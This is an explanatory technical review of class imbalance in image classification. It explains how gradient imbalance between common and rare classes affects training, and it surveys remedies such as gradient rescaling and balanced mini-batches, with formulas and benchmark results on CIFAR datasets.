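# Why rare classes are under-learned in long-tailed image classification, and the part played by gradient imbalance

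## Long-tailed and step-imbalanced training, and how rare classes fare

Image classifiers learn to assign pictures to a fixed list of classes from labelled examples, and outside the laboratory those examples rarely divide evenly among the classes. iNaturalist 2018, a collection of wildlife photographs, has 437,513 training images in 8,142 classes. Its imbalance ratio, written ρ, is 500, which means its largest class has 500 times as many images as its smallest (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2019, *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*). Researchers call such data long-tailed because a chart of the class sizes, sorted from largest to smallest, falls steeply and then continues in a long, low tail. Classifiers trained on long-tailed data do well on classes with many training images, called major classes, and badly on classes with few, called minor classes.

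### The network and its loss

The classifiers in question are convolutional neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Such a network has two parts. The feature extractor $f_\theta$, with parameters θ, turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, the image's features. The last layer holds one weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$. Multiplying the weight vector by the features, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the logit $z_c = w_c^\top f_\theta(x)$, the score of class $c$ for that image. The network predicts the class with the highest logit:

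$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \; w_c^\top f_\theta(x)$$

For training, the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the cross-entropy loss of an image with true label $y$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $y$:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \ell = -\log p_y$$

The loss is about 0.1 when the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when it gives it a probability of 0.01. At each step, stochastic gradient descent takes a small random batch of images, computes the gradient (how the loss changes with each parameter) and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. One pass through all the training images is an epoch.

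Plain training minimises the average loss over all images, with no correction for class size. Papers usually call it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Every image counts equally, so the classes do not. Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, makes this explicit by rewriting the average loss as a weighted sum over classes,

$$L = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{n} L_c$$

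where $n_c$ is the number of images in class $c$, $n$ is the total and $L_c$ is the average loss within the class. A class that supplies 0.4% of the images has 0.4% of the weight.

A classifier that does badly on a class may be under-fitting it, getting even the training images wrong, or over-fitting it, getting the training images right but unseen test images wrong. Comparing its accuracy on the training and test images shows which is happening.

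### How researchers build imbalanced versions of CIFAR

Most of the controlled experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures (32 by 32 pixels) with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images in each of ten classes. Cui and colleagues made it long-tailed by throwing training images away according to an exponential rule. With $C$ classes in order of size, class $c$ keeps

$$n_c = n_1 \, \rho^{-(c-1)/(C-1)}$$

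images. For ten classes and a ratio of 100, each class is about 0.6 times the size of the one before it. Rounding down gives 5000, 2997, 1796, 1077, 645, 387, 232, 139, 83 and 50 images, or 12,406 in all. The largest class alone makes up 40% of the set, and the five smallest together make up 7%.

In step imbalance, half the classes keep all their images and the other half are cut to one small size. For a ten-class dataset with 5,000 images per class, a ratio of 100 leaves five classes with 5,000 images and five with 50. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) used both long-tailed and step imbalance in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*. They pointed out that step imbalance clearly separates major from minor classes, which helps when an experimenter wants to change one thing at a time.

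The test set remains balanced, with 1,000 images of every class, so each class counts equally towards accuracy. A classifier for the step set that gets every major-class image right and every minor-class image wrong scores 50% on this test set. On a test set with the training proportions it would score 99%, because the major classes supply 25,000 of the 25,250 training images. An imbalanced test set would therefore hide the failure almost completely, even in applications where the rare class is the one that matters, such as an unusual medical finding.

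Cao and colleagues assume that images of a given class come from the same distribution in training and testing, and that only the class frequencies differ. Under this assumption, a rare class's test images are no more unusual or difficult than its training images.

### What plain training achieves

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and Compensating for Feature Deviation in Imbalanced Deep Learning*, trained a ResNet-32, a 32-layer network, on these sets without correcting for imbalance. They used batches of 128 randomly flipped and cropped images and trained for 200 epochs by default, extending this to 300 for some step-imbalanced sets where 200 were too few. The table gives accuracy on the balanced test sets, in per cent.

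| Imbalance ratio | CIFAR-10, long-tailed | CIFAR-10, step | CIFAR-100, long-tailed | CIFAR-100, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87.2 | 85.1 | 56.9 | 54.6 |
| 100 | 71.1 | 65.3 | 40.1 | 39.9 |
| 200 | 65.6 | 60.0 | 35.9 | 38.7 |

Cui and colleagues' ResNet-32 reached 93.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the full training set. At ratio 100, training on the long-tailed set therefore lowers accuracy by about 22 points and training on the step set lowers it by about 28, although the step set has twice as many images. The total number of images is therefore not what matters most. Five classes in the step set have only 50 images each, compared with one class in the long-tailed set.

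The loss in accuracy is uneven across classes. Ye and colleagues found that training accuracy was close to 100% for every class, including the smallest, but test accuracy dropped drastically for the minor classes. By a rough calculation on the step set, if the five major classes kept the 93.4% of balanced training, the five minor classes must have averaged about 37%. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports direct measurements on the long-tailed set, using a slightly different network that rescales features and weight vectors to a fixed length before multiplying them. At ratio 100, this network reached 71.3% overall, with 89.6% on the largest classes, 70.3% on the middle group and 53.4% on the smallest.

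By the definitions above, this is over-fitting of the minor classes, but imbalance does not always produce it. Ye and colleagues also trained a feature extractor on a different image set, kept it fixed, and fitted only a linear classifier to the long-tailed CIFAR-10 images. That classifier did badly on the minor classes in both training and testing, so it under-fitted them. The same class sizes led to opposite failures, depending on whether the network learned its features from the imbalanced images.

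Accuracy varies from run to run. On the step set at ratio 100, Cao and colleagues got 63.3%, two points below Ye and colleagues. On the long-tailed set, two plain runs in Ye and colleagues' paper reached 71.1% and 73.2%. A gap of a point or two between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better, but the 20-point gap between balanced and imbalanced training is much larger than this variation.

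CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with 500 training images each. At an imbalance ratio of 100, the long-tailed version has 500 images in its largest class, 5 in its smallest and 10,847 in total. Yuan calculates that a batch of 128 contains on average about six images of the largest class and 0.06 of the smallest, so the smallest class is missing from roughly 94% of batches. Plain training on the long-tailed version reaches about 40% accuracy, compared with 70.9% on the full dataset. Terven and colleagues measured 65.9% accuracy on classes with more than 100 images and 9.9% on classes with 20 or fewer. Yuan measured 10.8% on the rare classes.

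At ratio 200, accuracy is 38.7% on step-imbalanced CIFAR-100 and 35.9% on the long-tailed version, but the higher average does not mean that the minor classes are learned well. A classifier with 80% accuracy on the 50 major classes and 0% on the 50 minor ones would average 40%. The minor classes probably add so little to the average at ratio 100 that shrinking them further can hardly lower it, whereas raising the ratio in the long-tailed set shrinks every class except the largest.

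### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

The accuracies in the table come from work from 2019 to 2022 on small networks trained from random parameters. Part of the later progress has come from better training recipes. Ye and colleagues report that stronger image distortions, larger batches and 500 epochs of training raise accuracy from 71.1% to 79.1% on long-tailed CIFAR-10 at ratio 100, and from 40.1% to 45.9% on CIFAR-100, with no correction for class size.

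Methods built for imbalance do much better. In the comparison in *VICAL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the best earlier method reaches 87.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 57.6% on CIFAR-100 at ratio 100, and the paper's own method, which trains several classifiers together and pools their predictions, improves on the earlier results. *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (Hwang, Hur and Kim, 2026) reports 54.7% on CIFAR-100 with a single, larger network, a ResNet-34 trained from scratch. That network scores 31.7% on classes with 20 images or fewer, compared with the 11.9% the paper lists for plain training, but this is still 43 points below its 74.7% on classes with more than 100 images.

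Many practitioners would now fine-tune a foundation model, a large network already trained on a vast general collection of images, rather than start from random parameters. *SciLT* (2026) finds that fine-tuning brings large gains over training from scratch on ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, long-tailed subsets of two big collections of object and scene photographs, and that the rare classes gain most. On iNaturalist 2018 the gain is marginal, and accuracy on the common classes drops slightly. Small networks trained from scratch on CIFAR remain useful for controlled experiments, because they take little compute to train many times and the experimenter can set every class size.

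### The puzzle

Some loss of accuracy on a class with 50 images is no mystery, and Cao and colleagues put a formula to it. Let the margin $\gamma_c$ of a class be the smallest lead that the correct logit has over its nearest rival among the training images of that class. Their upper bound on the test error of the class then grows roughly as

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_c}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_c}}$$

for a given network. With equal margins, the bound for a class of 50 images is ten times the bound for a class of 5,000. This is a ceiling on the error, however, and it leaves open what actually goes wrong inside the network. Nor does it account for the direction of the mistakes: Ye and colleagues found that many misclassified test images of minor classes ended up in major classes.

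The network correctly labels almost every training image of a rare class. On new images from the same source, it gets nearly half wrong on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and about nine in ten wrong on CIFAR-100. *Procrustean Training for Imbalanced Deep Learning*, by Ye, Zhan and Chao, reports that the rarest class reached full training accuracy only as training was about to converge. Researchers have blamed the errors on new images on the influence of the major classes early in training, a shift between the features of training and test images (feature deviation), and a last layer that favours large classes. Several of these accounts appeal to "gradient imbalance", which can mean either that the major classes have the larger gradient summed over all their images, or that a single rare-class image has a larger gradient with respect to its own features than a major-class image does.

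## Two ways to measure gradient imbalance between classes

Gradient imbalance can be measured over a whole class or for a single image, and the two measures can give opposite results. Anand, Mehrotra and colleagues (1991) measured the class total in *An Improved Algorithm for Neural Network Classification of Imbalanced Training Sets*. They showed that in a two-class network with random starting weights, the expected length of each class's gradient is proportional to the number of training examples in the class, so the larger class has the larger gradient. Thirty years later, in *Procrustean Training*, Ye and colleagues measured the gradient for single images and found that it is much larger at the features of minor-class images than at those of major-class images.

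### The gradient at one image's features

Writing out the logarithm in the cross-entropy loss of an image with true label $y$ gives

$$\ell = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

A small increase in the logit $z_c$ raises the second term at the rate $p_c$, the probability the network gives to class $c$. It lowers the first term only if $c$ is the true class. So

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_c} = p_c - \mathbb{1}[c=y]$$

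where the last symbol is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. This difference between prediction and label is the network's error on that class. The features $f$ affect the loss only through the logits $z_c = w_c^\top f$, so the chain rule multiplies each error by the weight vector of its class and adds up the results:

$$\nabla_f \ell = -(1-p_y)\,w_y + \sum_{c \neq y} p_c\, w_c$$

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, call the two parts "pull" and "push". Training moves against the gradient, so it pulls the features towards the weight vector of the true class and pushes them away from the others. The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to $1-p_y$, so the gradient also equals $\sum_{c\neq y} p_c (w_c - w_y)$. If the network gives 95% of its probability to one major class for a minor-class image, nearly the whole gradient lies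 along the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. This difference is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, so the update moves the features straight across it.

With two classes the formula shrinks further. Let the label be 1 for the major class and 0 for the minor class, let $p$ be the probability of the major class, and let $w = w_1 - w_0$. Then

$$\nabla_f \ell = (p - y)\,w$$

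The length of an image's feature gradient is its error, $|p-y|$, times the length of $w$. Every image shares the same $w$, so these lengths differ only because of the error, which is at most 1. A confidently misclassified image therefore has nearly the largest gradient that the current $w$ allows, and a confidently and correctly classified image has almost none.

### The gradient summed over a class

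An optimiser cannot move features directly. It moves parameters, and each image's feature gradient passes back through the feature extractor to become a gradient on them. The per-class total gradient adds these up over all images of a class. It is easiest to see in the last layer, where the gradient of one image with respect to $w$ is its error times its features:

$$G_{\text{major}} = -\sum_{i \in \text{major}} (1-p_i)\, f_i, \qquad G_{\text{minor}} = \sum_{i \in \text{minor}} p_i\, f_i$$

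The signs are opposite, so if images of the two classes have similar features, as they tend to in an untrained network, the classes push $w$ in conflicting directions. Anand and colleagues proved that in networks with one hidden layer and positive inputs, the two class gradients are more than 90 degrees apart at the first step.

The errors that set the per-image gradient appear again here, but the total counts them once per image. Where features are alike in size and direction, the length of a class's total is about the number of images times the average error. Dividing one class by the other gives

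$$\frac{\|G_{\text{major}}\|}{\|G_{\text{minor}}\|} \approx \rho \times \frac{\text{average error on major images}}{\text{average error on minor images}}$$

The fraction on the right is the ratio of the per-image feature gradients, so the two measures differ by a factor of about $\rho$, the imbalance ratio. This relation is less accurate when features within a class point in different directions, because their contributions partly cancel.

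### An example with 5,000 major and 50 minor images

Suppose a two-class network gives every image the same probability of belonging to the major class. The table starts with that probability at 0.5 and increases it.

| | At the start | On the way | Class frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of the major class | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.990 |
| Error per major image | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0099 |
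| Error per minor image | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.990 |
| Summed error, major class | 2,500 | 500 | 49.5 |
| Summed error, minor class | 25 | 45 | 49.5 |
| Summed errors, major to minor | 100 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Errors per image, minor to major | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 100 to 1 |

At the start, every image has the same error, and the major class dominates the sum only because it has 100 times as many images. At 0.990, the share of major images in the data (5,000 out of 5,050), the two classes' sums are equal, and the error on each minor image is 100 times the error on each major image. In the middle column, the major class has the larger total gradient, while each minor image has a larger gradient than each major image.

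The sums balance at 0.990 because that is the major class's frequency. If the network can change only one number, a logit that it adds to every image alike, the gradient on that logit is the sum of the signed errors. At a prediction of 0.5 this is 25 minus 2,500, which pushes the logit strongly towards the major class. The gradient reaches zero only when the average prediction equals the class frequency. By then the average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.056, a drop of 92%, although the network still treats every image alike. The loss on each minor image has risen from 0.69 to 4.6, and the network labels all of them as major, which is the simplest form of the early minor-class drop.

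Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, describe the same change for whole networks. They find that the ratio between the lengths of the two classes' total gradients roughly follows the imbalance ratio at the beginning of training but not later. They also note that other things affect this ratio, such as one class being harder than another. When gradient descent converges, the two totals must be equal and opposite. Unless both are zero, the average gradient over minor images must then be about $\rho$ times as long as the average over major images, as in the last column.

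A real network may not start at 0.5. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) proved in *Initial Guessing Bias* that factors such as the activation function, depth and data preprocessing can make an untrained network assign every image to one class. A network that started at 0.9 for the major class would begin in the middle column, with totals of 11 to 1, while one that started at 0.1 would have totals of 4,500 to 5. The ratio of 100 is best read as typical of many random starts.

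The size of the gradient also depends on the loss function. Anand and colleagues trained with squared error on a sigmoid output $z$, for which the error signal is $(t-z)\,z\,(1-z)$ with target $t$. The factor $z(1-z)$ shrinks when the output is close to 0 or 1, even if the output is wrong. For a minor image, the signal falls from 0.125 at the start to about 0.01 at an output of 0.990, while the cross-entropy error doubles. The signal for a minor image is still 100 times that for a major image, but it is much weaker than it would be with cross-entropy. Their explanation of slow learning relies partly on this weakness, so it applies only partly to networks trained with cross-entropy.

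### Networks learn the class frequencies first

Real networks pass through something close to the last column. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, studied the best answer a learner can give while ignoring its input. This "optimal constant solution" is the average label for squared error and the set of class frequencies for cross-entropy.

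In the main task that Rubruck and colleagues used, learners had to attach three labels to each of eight inputs. Some labels belonged to several inputs and others to only one, so the labels differed in frequency. The researchers gave this task to simple linear networks, to small convolutional networks with handwritten MNIST digits as inputs, and to people, who learned over three days which plants belonged to which planets. Early in training, the outputs of the convolutional networks changed in the same way for every image and moved close to the optimal constant solution. They began to depend on the image only afterwards. The same happened with images from eight CIFAR-10 classes. The people also over-used the most common labels at first.

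The explanation starts with linear networks, where the mathematics is exact. When trained from small weights, these networks learn the patterns that link inputs to outputs one after another, strongest first. Most networks also have bias terms, which are adjustable constants that act like an extra input with the same value for every example. A bias term strengthens the pattern that all examples share, the link between the average input and the average output. Rubruck and colleagues proved that, under certain symmetry conditions on the data, this pattern is the strongest, so the network learns it first.

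Similarity between images can have the same effect even without bias terms. Convolutional networks without bias terms still moved to the optimal constant solution on ordinary MNIST digits. This phase disappeared when the experimenters placed each digit class in its own part of a larger image, so that images of different classes had nothing in common. Ordinary photographs are much closer to the unmodified digits, because in CIFAR-10, as in MNIST, a single pattern that is nearly constant across images dominates the similarities between them.

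To test class imbalance, the researchers trained the convolutional network on two MNIST digits, showing it one twice as often as the other. They used ten random starts and both squared error and cross-entropy. Under either loss, the outputs moved towards the class frequencies early in training. With cross-entropy, the outputs started fairly close to those frequencies and still moved closer. The researchers also solved exactly the case of a linear network that saw one example twice as often as another, and its early predictions leaned towards the more common example too. The ratio in these tests was only 2, so the constant solution gave the more common class a probability of 0.67, not far from where an unbiased network starts. The tests show that imbalance produces this early phase, but not how long it lasts at a ratio of 100.

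Evidence at higher ratios is less direct. In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained fully connected networks on 30 two-class datasets of tabular data, some with ratios above 100. On every dataset, accuracy on the larger class reached at least 99% within three epochs, while training accuracy on the smaller class usually fell to zero before recovering. A network that predicted from class frequencies alone would behave this way, but so would one that had begun to use its inputs and still preferred the larger class. In one exception, a dataset with a ratio of 110 whose two classes form clearly separate clusters, the network learned both classes at the same speed. In another, with a similar ratio but more than 1,290 examples of the smaller class, it learned that class more slowly but without the early collapse.

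### More than two classes

The two-class result does not carry over directly to more classes. Take step-imbalanced CIFAR-10 with five classes of 5,000 images and five of 50. A network that has learned only the class frequencies gives each major class a probability of 0.198 and each minor class 0.002. Its error on the true class is then 0.802 for a major image and 0.998 for a minor one, a per-image ratio of only 1.2. But the summed error of a major class is 80 times that of a minor class, because the network cannot yet tell one major class from another.

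In a ten-class problem, the large per-image gap in error appears only after the network has learned to tell the major classes apart while still ignoring the minor ones. Major images then have an error of about 0.01 and minor images still have 0.998, but the summed errors of a major and a minor class are nearly equal.

A small experiment supports this order. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a convolutional network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. The network separated the two major digits from each other by step 40, major from minor digits by step 150, and the two minor digits from each other by step 183. Their mathematical model predicts that the ratio of the time needed to learn the minor distinctions to the time needed for the major ones grows with the square root of the imbalance ratio. The model is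 equivalent to a linear network whose inputs have nothing in common, the kind of data on which Rubruck and colleagues found no frequency-only phase. A network can therefore learn major classes first even without that phase.

The early dominance of the majority classes does not have to last long to matter. *When majority rules, minority loses*, a theoretical paper from 2025, defines a "majority-training zone" in which reducing the total loss also reduces the majority's loss. It finds that, with random starting weights, this initial phase typically covers most of the distance the parameters travel, though not most of the training time.

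### A related measure in the last layer

Researchers who blame the last layer often use "gradient imbalance" in yet another sense. They look at the weight vector of one class and compare the pull from that class's own images with the push from everyone else's:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = \sum_{y_i = c} (1-p_c)\, f_i \;-\; \sum_{y_i \neq c} p_c\, f_i$$

Here $L$ is the loss summed over all images, and $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives class $c$ for image $i$. Yang and colleagues argue that under extreme imbalance the push dominates for a minor class, because few images belong to it and many belong to other classes. Two minor classes then receive almost the same push, and their weight vectors move closer together.

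On the ten-class step set, the push on a minor class far exceeds the pull at the start of training, when every probability is 0.1. The summed errors are 2,520 for the push and 45 for the pull. But the argument counts images and leaves out the probability $p_c$, which falls as the network learns that the class is rare. At the frequency-only solution, push and pull are equal at 49.9 each. The imbalance is therefore limited to early training, unless one adds up the gradients over time.

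*The Equalization Losses* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2022) measures the imbalance with a ratio accumulated over training. For each class, the method sums the absolute gradients at the class's logit from its own images and divides by the corresponding sum from all other images. On long-tailed datasets, including ImageNet-LT, the ratio was close to 1 for the largest classes and close to 0 for the smallest. On balanced datasets, it was close to 1 for every class. Because the ratio still includes the uneven gradients from early training after the current gradients have evened out, it describes the history of a class's weight vector better than its present state.

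The table lists these measures alongside the four main explanations for why models perform poorly on rare classes. The explanation based on feature shift does not involve gradients.

| Account | What it measures | Stage of training | Where it is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major classes dominate the early gradient | Per-class total gradient | The first steps, until the class totals balance | Major classes, by roughly the imbalance ratio |
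| Minor-class features shift between training and test | Feature deviation, which is a distance | Grows as training goes on | Minor classes |
| Large feature gradients cause that shift | Per-image feature gradient, averaged within a class | After the network has fitted the major classes but not the minor ones | Minor classes |
| The last layer is biased | Pull from a class's own images against push from all others, on its weight vector | Strongest at the start, or accumulated over the whole run | For a minor class, the push |

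## The view that major classes dominate the early gradient and minor classes are under-fitted

The oldest explanation for poor results on rare classes is that major classes dominate the gradient early in training. The major class starts with a larger total gradient than the minor class, so the first updates reduce its loss while increasing the minor class's, and the network fits the minor class late. Anand and colleagues published this explanation in 1993 for two-class networks, along with a remedy.

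### Stepping between the two class gradients

Anand and colleagues tracked the average error of each class during training. In a typical run the major class's error fell within a few iterations, while the minor class's error jumped at the first iteration and then took thousands more to come down. They explained this by proving that the gradients of the two classes start more than 90 degrees apart. When all inputs are positive, the direction in which an example changes a weight depends only on whether the network's output for it is too high or too low, so major and minor examples push every weight in opposite directions. The length of each class's total gradient is proportional to class size, so the sum of the two is close to the major-class gradient alone, and a descent step based on it increases the minor class's error.

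To fix this, they computed the two gradients separately and stepped along the line that bisects the angle between the two descent directions. Unless the gradients are exactly opposite, this line is less than 90 degrees from each direction, so a small step lowers both errors. They compared the method with ordinary training on three small problems, using five random starts for each and counting the iterations until the network classified all or nearly all training examples correctly. The bisector column shows results for the faster of two ways they tried to set the step length.

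| Problem | Minor and major examples | Ordinary training | Bisector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster of points among 25 | 25 and 600 | 19,532 to 43,755 | 116 to 869 |
| One spoken vowel against ten others | 45 and 450 | 1,910 to 2,340 | 100 to 383 |
| One iris species against two others | 50 and 100 | 1,390 to 1,500 | 163 to 466 |

Both methods used the same learning rate (the number that multiplies the gradient to set the step), which may not have suited ordinary training. In one run on the cluster problem, raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.055 cut ordinary training from 43,755 iterations to 5,416. Raising it further made training slower. The bisector needed 116 iterations at the original rate, so it was still about 47 times faster than ordinary training at 0.055.

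The same series of runs shows how large the drop can be. After a single step, the mean squared error on the minor examples was 0.49 at the lowest rate and 0.81 at the highest. The target output for those examples was 0.9, so a network that output zero for all of them would have an error of 0.9 squared, or 0.81.

These experiments measured how quickly a network fits its training examples, not how well it classifies new ones. The weak gradients of the squared-error loss caused part of the slow recovery.

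### When a step lowers the minor-class loss

Francazi and colleagues turned this picture into a general condition. They call the early fall in minor-class accuracy the "minority initial drop", and their analysis applies to any smooth loss. Split the total loss into a major-class part and a minor-class part, with gradients $g_{\text{maj}}$ and $g_{\text{min}}$. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\,(g_{\text{maj}} + g_{\text{min}})$. For a small step, the change in the minor-class loss is the product of its own gradient with this movement:

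$$\Delta L_{\text{min}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{min}} \cdot (g_{\text{min}} + g_{\text{maj}}) = -\eta\, \|g_{\text{min}}\|^2 \,(1 + C\cos\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the angle between the two gradients, and $C = \|g_{\text{maj}}\| / \|g_{\text{min}}\|$ is the ratio of their lengths. The minor-class loss falls only if

$$1 + C\cos\alpha > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \cos\alpha > -\frac{1}{C}$$

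If the gradients are equally long, the minor-class loss falls at any angle below 180 degrees. The limit drops to 120 degrees at $C = 2$, about 98 at $C = 7$ and about 91 at $C = 60$. For the major class the ratio is inverted, so at 60 to 1 the condition becomes $1 + \cos\alpha/60 > 0$, which holds at every angle. If the gradients are 100 degrees apart at this ratio, each step lowers the major-class loss and the total loss but raises the minor-class loss. In the small networks that Anand and colleagues analysed, the angle starts above 90 degrees, so at a ratio of 60 both losses can fall only if it exceeds 90 by less than one degree.

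Longer steps make the condition stricter, because moving far for the major class carries the parameters into regions where the minor-class gradient has changed. If $L$ bounds how quickly that gradient can change, the loss is sure to fall only when

$$1 + C\cos\alpha - L\eta\,(1 + C^2) > 0$$

With gradients at right angles, this allows a learning rate of up to $1/(2L)$ at $C = 1$, but only $1/(3601L)$ at $C = 60$. Francazi and colleagues also use a simple bowl-shaped loss to show that the angle condition does not come from a loose proof. Even for such losses, gradient descent cannot guarantee that every class improves at every step.

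The ratio $C$ starts near the imbalance ratio and shrinks as the network fits the major class. The minor class begins to improve once the major-class gradient has become small enough, which the researchers expect to take time proportional to the imbalance ratio. Their full-batch runs roughly match this. The same small network needed about 275 steps to reach 70% average recall at an imbalance ratio of 7, and 2,200 steps at a ratio of 60. Recall is the share of a class's images that the network labels correctly, and its average over the classes equals accuracy on a balanced test set.

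### Giving both classes the same length

If unequal length is the problem, dividing each class gradient by its own length should solve it. Francazi and colleagues analysed this update:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta \left( \frac{g_{\text{maj}}}{\|g_{\text{maj}}\|} + \frac{g_{\text{min}}}{\|g_{\text{min}}\|} \right)$$

The change in the minor-class loss becomes approximately $-\eta\,\|g_{\text{min}}\|\,(1 + \cos\alpha)$, which is negative unless the gradients are exactly opposite, a condition that no longer depends on the imbalance. Because both gradients now have length one, their sum points along the bisector that Anand and colleagues proposed. Only the length of the step differs. It is twice the learning rate when the gradients point the same way, and it shrinks towards zero as they approach opposite directions.

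The researchers prove that, for smooth losses whose gradients never point in exactly opposite directions, each class's gradient becomes small at some point in training, with a bound that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of steps. Because a small gradient does not guarantee a low loss, they also assume that a class's gradient stays large while its loss is well above its minimum. Under this assumption, each class's loss approaches its minimum at a rate of one over the number of steps.

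These guarantees weaken as the angle $\alpha$ between the two classes' gradients approaches 180 degrees. The bound has $1 + \cos\alpha$ in its denominator, so it is about 66 times looser at 170 degrees than at 90. Large angles are likely early in training, when images of both classes still have similar features. The guarantee that no class's loss ever rises also requires small steps, and in some of the researchers' runs the best-performing learning rate was too large for it to hold.

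The main test used CIFAR-10 classes merged into two groups, with 30,000 training images of animals and 500 of vehicles, to train a small convolutional network on the whole set at every step. Under plain gradient descent, recall rose to 100% on animals and fell to zero on vehicles after a single update. When the two groups' gradients were scaled to the same length, recall on vehicles did not collapse. After about 200 updates, the scaled version had passed the best result that plain gradient descent reached in 3,500.

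They repeated the comparison on other datasets built from CIFAR. The table gives peak recall (%) on balanced test sets and the number of updates needed to reach 70% recall on the two-class sets or 30% on CIFAR-10.

| Training set and network | Imbalance ratio | Recall, plain | Recall, scaled | Updates, plain | Updates, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles, small network | 60 | 73.3 | 87.6 | 2,200 | 122 |
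| Trucks and cars, small network | 7 | 80.4 | 82.8 | 272 | 17 |
| Horses and deer, small network | 7 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 280 | 13 |
| Trucks and cars, VGG16 | 7 | 81.0 | 88.8 | 580 | 200 |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10, small network | 100 | 41.6 | 50.4 | 170 | 16 |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 100 | 13.5 | 14.4 | 640 | 310 |

(For CIFAR-100 the paper prints a threshold of 30%, which neither method reached. It is probably a misprint for the 10% used in the paper's other CIFAR-100 runs.)

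Rescaling gradients sped up early learning in every case, but on CIFAR-100 it raised recall by less than a point. Francazi and colleagues argue that an imbalance ratio of 100 matters less when spread over 100 classes, because classes adjacent in size have almost the same number of images. They attribute the difficulty of CIFAR-100 to the very small number of images per class, which rescaling cannot change.

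### Why scaling fails with small batches

Practical training uses small random batches, and there the scaled update still produced the drop. A batch drawn at random contains few minor images, so the average gradient over those images is a poor estimate of the gradient for the whole class. Dividing by its length corrects how far the step goes but not where it points. Francazi and colleagues call this directional noise. If $m$ is the number of images of a class in the batch, $g$ is the class's average gradient over the full training set and $Z$ is the random deviation of a single image's gradient, the share of the unit-length step that points along $g$ is approximately

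$$1 - \frac{\|Z\|^2 \sin^2\theta}{2\,m\,\|g\|^2}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $Z$ and $g$. The shortfall is inversely proportional to $m$, so at a ratio of 60 it is about 60 times as large for the minor class.

Suppose a batch has 120 major images and 2 minor ones, and a single image's gradient deviates from its class average, at right angles, by three times the length of that average. The approximation breaks down for so few images, but the geometry can be worked out exactly. The component of each class's unit step along its true descent direction is about 96% of the step's length for the major class and 43% for the minor class. If the noise cancels out over many batches, the minor-class loss changes on average in proportion to $-(0.43 + 0.96\cos\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two classes' average gradients. The loss therefore falls only if $\alpha$ is less than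 about 116 degrees, compared with 91 degrees for plain descent and 180 for scaling with the full training set.

The researchers tested this explanation by correcting for the noise. On the set with 5,000 trucks and 714 cars, they scaled the minor class's unit step so that both classes moved equally far along their true gradients. The drop disappeared, and recall on cars rose from the start of training. The method is too slow for ordinary use because it needs the gradient over the entire training set, which they recomputed every five steps.

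A solution that takes less computation is to put the same number of images from each class in every batch, drawing minor images repeatedly. The total gradients of both classes then have equally noisy directions and start out at similar lengths, so there is less need for scaling. Across all their experiments, Francazi and colleagues found the drop with ordinary batches and never with balanced ones. Balanced batches also worked better than the noise correction, which amplifies the random part of the minor-class step along with the useful part.

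The next table gives results for mini-batch training. Each cell shows peak test recall in per cent, followed by the number of updates needed to reach a threshold of 70% for two classes, 40% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for CIFAR-100.

| Training set and network | Ordinary batches | Balanced batches | Balanced batches and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and deer, small network | 78.4 (2,200) | 90.3 (24) | 92.3 (15) |
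| Animals and vehicles, small network | 81 (1,540) | 89.3 (11) | 94.2 (5) |
| Trucks and cars, VGG16 | 88.3 (2,400) | 93.5 (410) | 95.1 (111) |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10, small network | 44.6 (5,300) | 71.1 (250) | 71.8 (62) |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 15.2 (420) | 39.2 (140) | 38.0 (210) |

Balanced batches added 26 points on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and 24 on CIFAR-100, but the plain baselines were weak. Ye and colleagues' ResNet-32 reached 71.1% and 40.1% without any correction on sets with the same imbalance ratio, about what balanced batches achieved here. A better-trained network would probably gain much less. The differences in speed, which range from 3-fold to about 140-fold, are stronger evidence that the imbalance in class totals delays learning.

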